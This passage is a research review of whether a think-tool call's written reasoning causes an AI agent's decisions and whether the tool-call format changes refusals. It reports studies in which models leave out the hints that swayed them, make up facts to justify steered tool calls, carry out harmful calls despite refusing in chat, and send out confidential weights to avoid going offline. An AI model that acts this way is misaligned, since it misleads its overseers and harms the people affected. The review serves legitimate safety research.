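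In the cancellation example, the agent writes a thought that mentions the shop's rule, then asks the customer before cancelling. The thought causes this decision if the agent would have cancelled the order without writing it. If the agent was going to ask anyway, the thought only reports the decision when the rule was the real reason. It justifies a decision already made when the agent had some other reason, such as the customer's hesitant tone, and wrote down the rule because it sounded more acceptable.

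These can overlap. The customer's tone might lead the model to write about the rule, and the written rule might then lead it to ask. The thought would then be a cause of the decision but leave out the tone that prompted it. So we need separate experiments to test whether a thought affects the decision and whether it gives the real reasons.

### Changing the thought

Think calls are convenient for these experiments. The model stops at the closing marker, so a researcher can edit the argument before starting the model again. The usual faithfulness tests would look like this in the cancellation example:

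| Test | What the researcher does | What to expect if the thought causes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the thought short | Keeps only the first sentence | The agent asks less often |
| Insert an error | Writes that the agent can cancel single items | The agent tries to cancel one item |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the thought but keeps its meaning | No change |
| Filler | Replaces the thought with dots | The agent decides as it would without a thought |
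| Plant a hint | Adds a suggestion to the customer's message and leaves the thought alone | Nothing in particular: this test checks whether the thought mentions the suggestion |

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran the first four tests on plain-text reasoning from a 175-billion-parameter chat model. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. For the first test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. For the second, they had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue. In one problem, 24% of TV owners have at least four TVs. When the altered reasoning gave the figure as 20%, the model carried the mistake through and chose a wrong option.

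These are the results for five of the tests. The first two columns of numbers give roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where they cut or altered the reasoning:

| Test | Cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 12% | 23% | −4.7 |
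| MMLU (exam questions) | 12% | 21% | 3.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 0.8 |

On ARC Easy, the reasoning had almost no effect on the answer. On LogiQA, it often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. The figures for inserted mistakes may be somewhat too high, because the model sampled new reasoning after each mistake, and new reasoning can change an answer even without a mistake.

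Paraphrasing made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that accuracy depended on the meaning of the reasoning rather than its exact wording. Filler gave no benefit in this model.

Another test is to reverse the order of reasoning and action. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* compares models that reason and then act with models that decide and then explain. An explanation that comes after the decision can't have caused it. An agent could likewise act first and make its think call afterwards. If its decisions stayed the same, the thought probably wasn't contributing much to them.

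### Planting a hint

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the best-known hint test. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 reasoning tasks and nudged the models towards particular answers. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer.

In one question, Claude had to judge whether it is plausible to say that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Claude normally wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. After a run of examples with the answer (A), it wrote that the phrase isn't common in soccer and chose (A), "implausible". Such nudges lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported a nudged answer, and only one mentioned the nudge.

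The reasoning in these cases was misleading, but it may have helped produce the wrong answers while hiding where the argument came from. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the nudges harmed answers with reasoning more than answers without it.

Reasoning models do better on hint tests, but not by much. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, with hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. For worrying hints, such as a prompt saying the answer came from unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

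Anthropic then trained Claude on hard maths and coding problems to make it rely more on its reasoning. At first Claude mentioned hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It chose them more than 99% of the time, but in most scenarios it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

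*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It takes cases that fail the hint test, replaces all of the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If the answer changes, it counts the reasoning as faithful. This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes that the reasoning did nothing because it doesn't mention the hint. But the test checks whether the reasoning affects the answer, not whether it gives the real reasons, which are what someone needs when reading a think call to find out why an agent cancelled an order.

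### Reading the decision in advance

Researchers use probes to look for the decision inside the model before there is any text to edit. They record the model's activations at the last token of the prompt and train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict from them what the model will do. Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC. An AUROC of 0.95 means the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one 95% of the time. Guessing gives 0.5.

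Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark called When2Tool to study when models call tools they don't need. It covers arithmetic, factual knowledge and procedures such as tracing a program, at three levels of difficulty:

- Models can mostly solve the easy tasks without a tool. They might have to add 20 and 20 or name the capital of France.
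- They sometimes solve the medium tasks without one.
- They almost never solve the hard tasks without one. These include arithmetic with numbers in the trillions and questions about invented people and events.

Models called tools far too often. Llama 3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools sparingly also stopped calls they needed, and accuracy on hard tasks fell by an average of 11.1 points across six models. Sun and colleagues then tested a baseline they call Reason-then-Act, which tells models to reason in text about whether a tool is necessary before acting. When this was combined with the instruction to use tools sparingly, the loss on hard tasks grew to 29.3 points.

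Part of this loss came from formatting failures, in which the Llama models wrote that they would call a tool but never produced a valid call. Even without advice to hold back, reasoning before the call lowered Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%. Plain-text reasoning can evidently interfere with the tool call that follows, at least in these models.

The probes predicted whether a task needed a tool better than the models' written assessments did, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. Sun and colleagues conclude that models already encode when they need tools but fail to act on that information. However, they labeled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one, so the probes predict need rather than whether the model will decide to call a tool.

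A model can need a tool and still never call it. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a web-search tool and asked them to describe people and things. Mistral 3.1-24B never searched, although in hindsight it should have for 51% of them. Because its decisions were all the same, even a perfect probe for need would give no information about them. Wu and colleagues also found that classifiers reading the activations generally predicted need better than the models' own reports, but couldn't reliably predict whether a search would help.

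Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, come closer to the question by predicting what the model will do. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, in which the model either calls a tool or doesn't. The cancellation example fits this setup, because cancelling an order is a tool call and asking the customer isn't.

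Before the first token of reasoning, the probe's AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. It dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose almost to 1 by the end. The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one made at the end more than 80% of the time, which is strong evidence of an early leaning. In the remaining cases, the prediction changed either because the model's leaning changed or because the early probe was wrong.

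### Why a good prediction doesn't make the thought idle

With *c* for the conversation, *t* for the thought and *d* for the decision, as before, the chance of a particular decision before the model has written anything is

P(*d* | *c*) = Σ P(*t* | *c*) · P(*d* | *c*, *t*),

where the sum runs over every thought the model might write. A probe estimates the left side. Whether the thought matters depends on the last term, which can vary a lot between thoughts even when the total is close to 0 or 1.

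A model might write about the shop's rule in nine runs out of ten, always asking when it does and always cancelling when it leaves the rule out. Someone who predicts "ask" every time would be right 90% of the time because the model usually writes the same kind of thought, but the thought still determines the decision in every run.

A probe may also pick up information already evident in the prompt, such as whether any of the listed tools fits the request. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) checked for this with an agent that had to track which files were locked. Probes recovered the state of the locks in Qwen3-8B with 79% accuracy, averaged over locked and unlocked files, while a classifier that only weighed the words in the prompt got 77%.

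The timing of the probe also matters. *Why2Speak* warns that a probe at the end of the reasoning may just pick up what the model has written, so agreement between the probe and the written reasoning doesn't show that the stated reason was there beforehand. In the model it tested, the decision became readable only late in the reasoning, so early commitment is not a general rule.

### Pushing the model towards the other decision

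Interventions can show that something affects the decision, which a probe can't. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations recorded before the reasoning in cases where the model went on to call a tool, and subtracted the average for cases where it didn't. The result is a direction **v** in the model's activations. They then added a multiple of it while the model was running:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**,

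where **h** is the original activation and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards a call and a negative one pushes away from it. At the strongest setting, the push reversed this share of decisions, with 100 cases in each cell:

| Model and benchmark | From no call to a call | From a call to no call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
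| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none, so the effect wasn't due to general disruption.

The reasoning often changed to suit the new decision, which looks like justification after the fact. When a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, it normally replied that it couldn't play music. When pushed toward a call, it wrote that the request was about playing music and not about the volume, but it called the tool anyway and set the volume to 100. Two other models classified the changes in reasoning. They gave the same classification for 58 of the When2Call cases in which Qwen switched to making a call, and in 53 of those they judged that Qwen had invented facts or intentions to support the call.

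However, Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the push both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so they influenced the reasoning and the final choice directly. The experiment therefore can't show that the model's state before the reasoning was enough to fix the decision. With thinking off, the same push moved only 29% of Qwen's When2Call decisions towards a call, compared with 62% with thinking on. Some of the effect may have gone through the written reasoning, although a longer reply also gives the push more tokens to act on.

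A researcher could test the written reasoning separately from the early state by giving an unmodified copy of the model the reasoning produced under the push. If that copy also set the volume to 100, the text alone would be enough to produce the effect. To test the early state alone, the researcher could apply the push only at the last token of the prompt.

Sun and colleagues intervened on the text instead. When their probe predicted that a task didn't need a tool, the software started the reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." When the probe predicted the opposite, the software started the reply by saying that the model needed one. Across the six models, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The Llama models partly ignored the added sentence, but it often changed whether the Qwen models made a call, so any leaning those models had could still be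 influenced.

### Does the reasoning matter more on hard tasks?

The main objection to this evidence that written reasoning doesn't affect the answer is that the tasks were too easy. A model has to get the answer from its written steps only when it can't work it out internally. Otherwise, it can write almost anything before answering. Anthropic makes this point about its own hint tests, which didn't require the models to reason in writing.

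Lanham and colleagues found early support for it. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, reasoning changed answers more often when the sum was longer and when the model was smaller. On seven of their eight multiple-choice tests, reasoning also changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer with a probe, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and by having another model read the text so far. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, long before the other model could infer the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance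 and improved gradually.

To compare the tests, Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA, so the text and the internal state progressed together on the hard GPQA questions. The contrast was much weaker for gpt-oss, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227. They also stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident, which saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. Evidently, the model didn't need most of its reasoning to answer the easy MMLU questions.

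The largest test of the argument is by Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer:

| Test | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
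| School maths | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma nearly always ignored a wrong number in a school maths problem, but it followed the error 64.5% of the time when Jia and Mu made the same kind of change in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic. They attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error.

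Those percentages make difficulty look more important than it is. The type of error also mattered in the multistep arithmetic, where Gemma followed 64.5% of numerical errors but only 18.6% of misleading statements. In two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, it followed numerical errors less than 20% of the time. Errors seem to do the most damage when the task is hard and the model needs the corrupted step.

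The MMLU results avoid some of these problems because every subject uses the same format and the same kinds of error. The rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. But many of the planted errors were confident false statements, and a model that is unsure of a fact may believe what it reads. The text would then influence the answer, but that wouldn't show that the model had needed its own reasoning. Training also matters, since the DeepSeek model followed few errors even on tests where its accuracy was low.

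Jia and Mu's probes could predict whether Gemma would follow an error, but pushing along a single direction, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did, almost never changed the outcome. Pushing along eight directions together stopped the model from following the error in 14 of the 57 cases where it had done so. Researchers may therefore be able to predict a behaviour accurately without having found what controls it.

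Anthropic found that models were less likely to mention a hint when the question was harder, which seems to point the other way. The two findings are compatible if models are more likely to use a hint on a hard question, since they can take the answer from it instead of working it out. Difficulty makes the reasoning more likely to affect the decision when there is no shortcut, but a model that takes a shortcut on a hard question may still not mention it.

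### Giving an agent the wrong reasoning

Most of these tests use exam questions. Mouseli and Moayedi's file experiment is closer to customer service, because the agent has to follow a rule while circumstances change. The agent must move unlocked log files to an archive and leave locked files alone. Occasionally, the agent learns from a message that a file's lock has changed but not whether the file is now locked, so it has to work that out from the history.

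They stopped the agent at 400 points and varied what came before its next command. The table shows the share of attempts to move or delete a file that broke the rule:

| What came before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| Dots, as many as the tokens in its reasoning | 46.6% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 82.1% | 40.0% |
| A correct table of the locks | 31.7% | 15.6% |
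| The model's own reasoning | 5.8% | 4.3% |

Most of these percentages rest on about 50 attempts, but the difference between the first and last rows is far too big to be chance. Dots didn't help, so the extra computation wasn't enough. More surprisingly, a correct table of the locks helped much less than the model's own reasoning. The reasoning seems to have helped the model both work out the facts and use them to choose a safe command.

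They then wrote pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43 pairs, although the history still showed the file was locked. When they kept the reasoning the same and changed the history, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs. In these cases the reasoning was a cause of the decision.

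Changing only the sentences about the lock altered the move in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the plan in the reasoning more than the facts. Inserting a false fact into a think call could therefore be too weak a test. If the inserted fact is that the agent can cancel single items, but the thought still ends with "I should ask before I cancel anything," the agent will probably ask. A researcher should change the conclusion as well.

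The swap had less effect on Qwen3.5-9B when the lock had changed during the episode, because that model rarely moved the file with or without swapped reasoning.

Old reasoning can also mislead an agent, which matters for a think tool because its thoughts stay in the context. Mouseli and Moayedi tested Qwen3-8B in 75 cases where it had correctly noted that a file was unlocked and a later event then locked it. When the model acted without new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases if its notes were kept and in 10 if they were removed. With both the notes and new reasoning, it moved the file in 21. A think call that says an order is still pending could do similar harm once the order has shipped, particularly if the model doesn't think again before it acts. In episodes of sixteen turns, however, keeping all the earlier reasoning cut rule-breaking from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the agent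 also reasoned at every step.

### Running the same test in both formats

None of these experiments compared the same reasoning in a tool call and in plain text. They varied whether the model reasoned or what the reasoning said. Mouseli and Moayedi placed the reasoning in the model's built-in thinking block, while Lanham and colleagues used ordinary text. Sun and colleagues compared prompts with and without written reasoning, and Esakkiraja and colleagues switched built-in thinking on and off.

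The swap would be easy to adapt. A researcher could write two versions of the cancellation case, one whose rules let the agent cancel single items and one whose rules don't, then collect a thought from each and exchange them. Doing this once with think calls and once with the same words in plain text would show whether models follow a thought more closely in one format. Suppose the wrong thought changed 40 out of 100 decisions in plain text and 60 in a think call. The thought would then have more influence in the call format, even if both formats led to the same decisions whenever the thought was right.

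## Does a tool-call format change refusals and other choices about values?

A tool-call format can probably change what a model is willing to do, but nobody appears to have tested this with a think tool. In the closest comparison, a model chose harmful actions much more often when it had to reply with a tool call than when it described its next step in a sentence. However, the two prompts also differed in how they let the model refuse. In other studies, the wording, the likely consequences or the system instructions changed along with the format.

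### The same request as text and as a tool call

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B goals that it could protect only by doing something harmful. In one scenario, it will go offline for ten minutes unless it sends confidential model weights to an outside organization. They wrote 94 scenarios and varied the end of the prompt, which tells the model how to reply. These are the percentages of each outcome:

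| Form of the reply | Harmful action | Refusal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter, A or B | 37.5 | 62.5 | Not possible |
| One sentence | 47.8 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| One tool call | 73.8 | 13.1 | 13.1 |

The 26-point difference between the last two rows is far too large to be chance. But the sentence prompt explicitly invited the model to refuse or escalate. In the tool version, the model had to choose from five tools and could refuse only by calling `finish_task` with the status "declined". The software also enforced JSON, so the model couldn't start its reply with "I won't". The tool call may have raised the harmful rate partly by making refusal a less obvious option.

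A second experiment supports this explanation. Jaipersaud and Creager put an answer, A or B, into the conversation as if the model had chosen it, then asked for a tool call. This time, refusing had its own tool, listed alongside the harmful one. They told the model it could reconsider, but its call nearly always matched the earlier choice. It took the harmful action in 2,483 of 2,520 cases after the harmful letter and in 71 of 2,520 after the refusing letter. They tested only one, fairly old model, but the tool-call format did not override a refusal that was already in the context.

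Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared harmful requests in chat with matching requests to models that had tools. The requests covered finance, healthcare, education and law, and fixed rules identified unsafe calls, which the software never ran. The last column counts only requests that the model had refused in chat:

| Model | Did not refuse in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call after refusing in chat |
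|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |

The last column shows that a refusal in chat often doesn't carry over to tool use. But the column leaves out changes in the other direction, so by itself it makes tools look harmful for every model. In three of the five models, unsafe calls were less common than failures to refuse in chat. Those models weren't necessarily safer with tools, because a model can give harmful help in text without making a call.

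The wording also changed, since the tool prompts named specific tools to use and the chat prompts didn't mention any. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the failures to the availability of tools alone.

### Choosing to call before seeing the result

A refusal can also depend on what a tool returns. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, counted conversations in which a model refused in words but also made a forbidden call. When the system prompt encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, 211 of its 266 written refusals came with a forbidden call. They looked for the refusal in the final message, after the tools had returned data, so a model could have fetched a record and then declined to share it because its contents were sensitive.

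*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring whether the model makes the call at all. The user supplies a web address and asks the model to use the page for a harmful task. The model has one tool, which fetches the page. It chooses whether to call the tool before seeing the page, so the page's contents can't influence that choice, but whatever the address and the tool's description suggest about the page still could.

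They ran 296 harmful requests on seven open models and compared them with requests to summarize the same pages. They also checked whether the model wrote a refusal in the same turn as the call, again before any result:

| Model | Called on harmful requests | Called on summary requests | Harmful-request calls with a written refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 64.2% | 100.0% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 70.3% | 100.0% | 11.5% |
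| Hermes 3-8B | 84.5% | 99.7% | 44.0% |
| Granite 3.1-8B | 44.3% | 100.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 95.3% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 100.0% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.3% | 43.2% |

All seven models called the tool less often when the request was harmful, so they were not just calling it whenever it was available. Overall, 33.6% of the calls on harmful requests came with a written refusal. Mistral-7B rarely called the tool, but it gave a harmful answer without calling it on 59.5% of the requests, so the absence of a call did not always mean a refusal.

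To find out what the models were responding to, Nawal and colleagues divided 147 requests into three parts: a harmful topic, such as a controlled drug; a requested operation, such as explaining how to make it; and a detail, such as "step by step". They replaced or removed each part in every combination, which gave eight versions of each request. The effect of the operation is the average fall in the call rate when the harmful operation is present, across the four combinations of the other parts:

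[(86.3 − 74.0) + (84.8 − 66.3) + (83.3 − 70.6) + (81.6 − 48.8)] / 4 = 19.1 percentage points.

The harmful topic lowered the call rate by 8.2 points on average and the detail lowered it by 6.8, but these effects depended strongly on what else the request contained. Adding only the harmful topic to a neutral request lowered the rate from 86.3% to 84.8%, while adding the detail to a request that already had the harmful topic and operation lowered it from 66.3% to 48.8%. The models seem to have responded mainly to the complete harmful request. However, only the complete request kept its original wording, and GPT-4o wrote the other seven versions, so the wording could explain part of the drop to 48.8%.

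Most replacements for harmful operations were neutral verbs such as "describe" or "discuss". The verb alone probably doesn't explain the higher call rate, because changing "write" to "discuss" made calls less likely for the coding requests in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*.

The effect of the harmful operation varied widely across models. It reduced calls by 40.1 points in Llama 3.2-3B and 2.6 points in Mistral-Nemo, but increased them by 6.1 points in Mistral-7B. In three closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, it reduced calls by 22.8 to 51.0 points.

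### Do refusals and calls share an internal signal?

Nawal and colleagues also looked for directions in the models' activations, as in the experiments on early decisions. One direction separated requests with a harmful operation from those with a neutral one. Another separated the harmful requests on which the model called the tool from those on which it didn't. The two directions were roughly opposite in every model, with cosine similarities from −0.44 to −0.95, where −1 means exactly opposite.

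To test whether this correlation affects behaviour, they removed the first direction while the models handled requests that hadn't been used to find it. Compared with removing a random direction, this raised the call rate by 2.0 to 9.5 points in four models and had no clear effect in the other three. In Mistral-7B, it also raised the call rate on requests with a neutral operation, so the direction wasn't specific to harm.

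They then found a direction for written refusals, using conversations without the tool. Steering along this direction changed tool calling in four models, from a fall of 71.4 points in Mistral-Nemo to a rise of 11.9 points in Qwen. The steering strength varied between models, so the sizes of the changes aren't directly comparable. But the results suggest that written refusals and tool calls partly depend on the same internal signal in some models.

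Gupta and colleagues found a similar partial connection. In four of their five models, a signal associated with refusal was weaker with tools than in chat. Restoring it to its chat level eliminated 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly by stopping the model from making any tool calls.

Training gives another reason to think the two are connected. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 80 plain-text refusals and 80 ordinary answers, with no tool calls. Three models then called the tool less often on harmful requests but still made nearly all the harmless calls. Their rate of harmful calls fell by 61.5 points for Mistral-Nemo, 54.8 for Hermes 3 and 19.6 for Llama 3.1-8B. The other four models lost more of their ordinary tool use or produced broken output. As with the alignment training described earlier, training in one format can affect behavior in another,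 but only three models showed this without those problems, and each was trained only once.

### Format, consequences and instructions

A model that refuses in chat but acts through a tool may be responding to the format, to the apparent consequences of acting, or to instructions that come with the tools.

Format alone can change a choice when no answer is better than another. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked models for things such as a word or a colour, with and without the instruction "Reply with JSON only". The models had no tools, and no software enforced the JSON. Adding the instruction changed 53% of the models' stable default answers. For example, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as its colour in chat but always did in JSON. Refusals may be less sensitive to format, because companies train models to refuse some requests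 but don't train them to stick to a favourite colour.

Apparent consequences can affect models' decisions even when the format stays the same. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models decided the same moral dilemmas with and without a description of the consequences. Their decisions differed in 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. The description may have caused these differences, although some decisions might have changed on a rerun anyway.

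But a model can describe a consequence correctly without acting on it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports tests in a simulated environment that varied the number of edits to the summary of earlier work in the model's context. With more edits, Claude Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it attacked just as often. The investigation left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it was too aware that it was in a simulation; such tests reveal little if the model doesn't believe the consequences are real.

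Cartagena and Teixeira provide the best evidence on instructions. They kept the tools and requests the same and changed a short passage in the system prompt. These are the shares of conversations without a forbidden call:

| Model | No added instruction | Told to check authorization | Told to use tools proactively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
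| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

The instructions changed GPT-5.2's score by 57 points. DeepSeek improved in the last column mostly because it made fewer calls of any kind. Claude also scored high in large part because it rarely used tools. With no added instruction, it made no calls in 74% of conversations. In conversations with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

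This matters for think tools because developers often add advice about checking rules and permissions. If refusals became more common, that advice could be the cause, just as it may have caused some of the gains in policy-following on τ-bench.

### What about a tool that openly does nothing?

Results from tools that an agent believes are real don't show how a think tool affects its decisions. Calling a payment tool commits the agent to an action, but after calling a think tool it still has to decide what to do. An agent may also call a real tool to get information it needs for a decision. With a think tool, any effect on the agent's willingness to act would have to come from the thought, the format or the instructions. The thought might lead the agent to notice a rule and refuse, or to find a justification and proceed.

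Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, tested an openly inert tool for a different choice, whether to leave a conversation. Models could signal that they would prefer to leave by calling the tool in one version and by writing the word "SWITCHCONVERSATION" in another. Both versions had nearly identical instructions, including a statement that using the option would not affect the current conversation. In a third version, the researchers inserted a message to ask the model directly whether it wanted to leave.

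Models could leave by calling a tool, writing a word or answering a direct question. The method substantially changed which prompts led a model to leave, while rewording the instructions mostly changed how often it left. This is some evidence that how a model expresses a preference can affect the preference. But the comparison includes the direct question, which differs from the tool in more than format. In one set of tests, Qwen2.5-7B seemed reluctant to use either the tool or the written word, so being asked directly may matter more than whether the answer is a tool call.

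For moral choices, the closest design uses reflection in plain text. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tells one group of computer-use agents to consider safety, privacy and ethics, and gives another group the same instruction plus a request to reflect before acting. The difference between the groups shows the effect of the request. A third group could reflect in a think call, to test whether the format matters. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), which compares what a model judges to be right with what it does, has a useful control for such a test. It offers the same lettered options both times, so refusing is equally easy in both conditions.

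No published study appears to have compared moral or policy choices with and without a no-op reflection call, or refusals after the same reasoning in a think call and in plain text. In the inserted-letter experiment, once the context contained a clear choice, the next action followed it about 98% of the time. This suggests that a think call is more likely to change a refusal by leading the model to a different conclusion in the thought than by changing whether the model acts on that conclusion.
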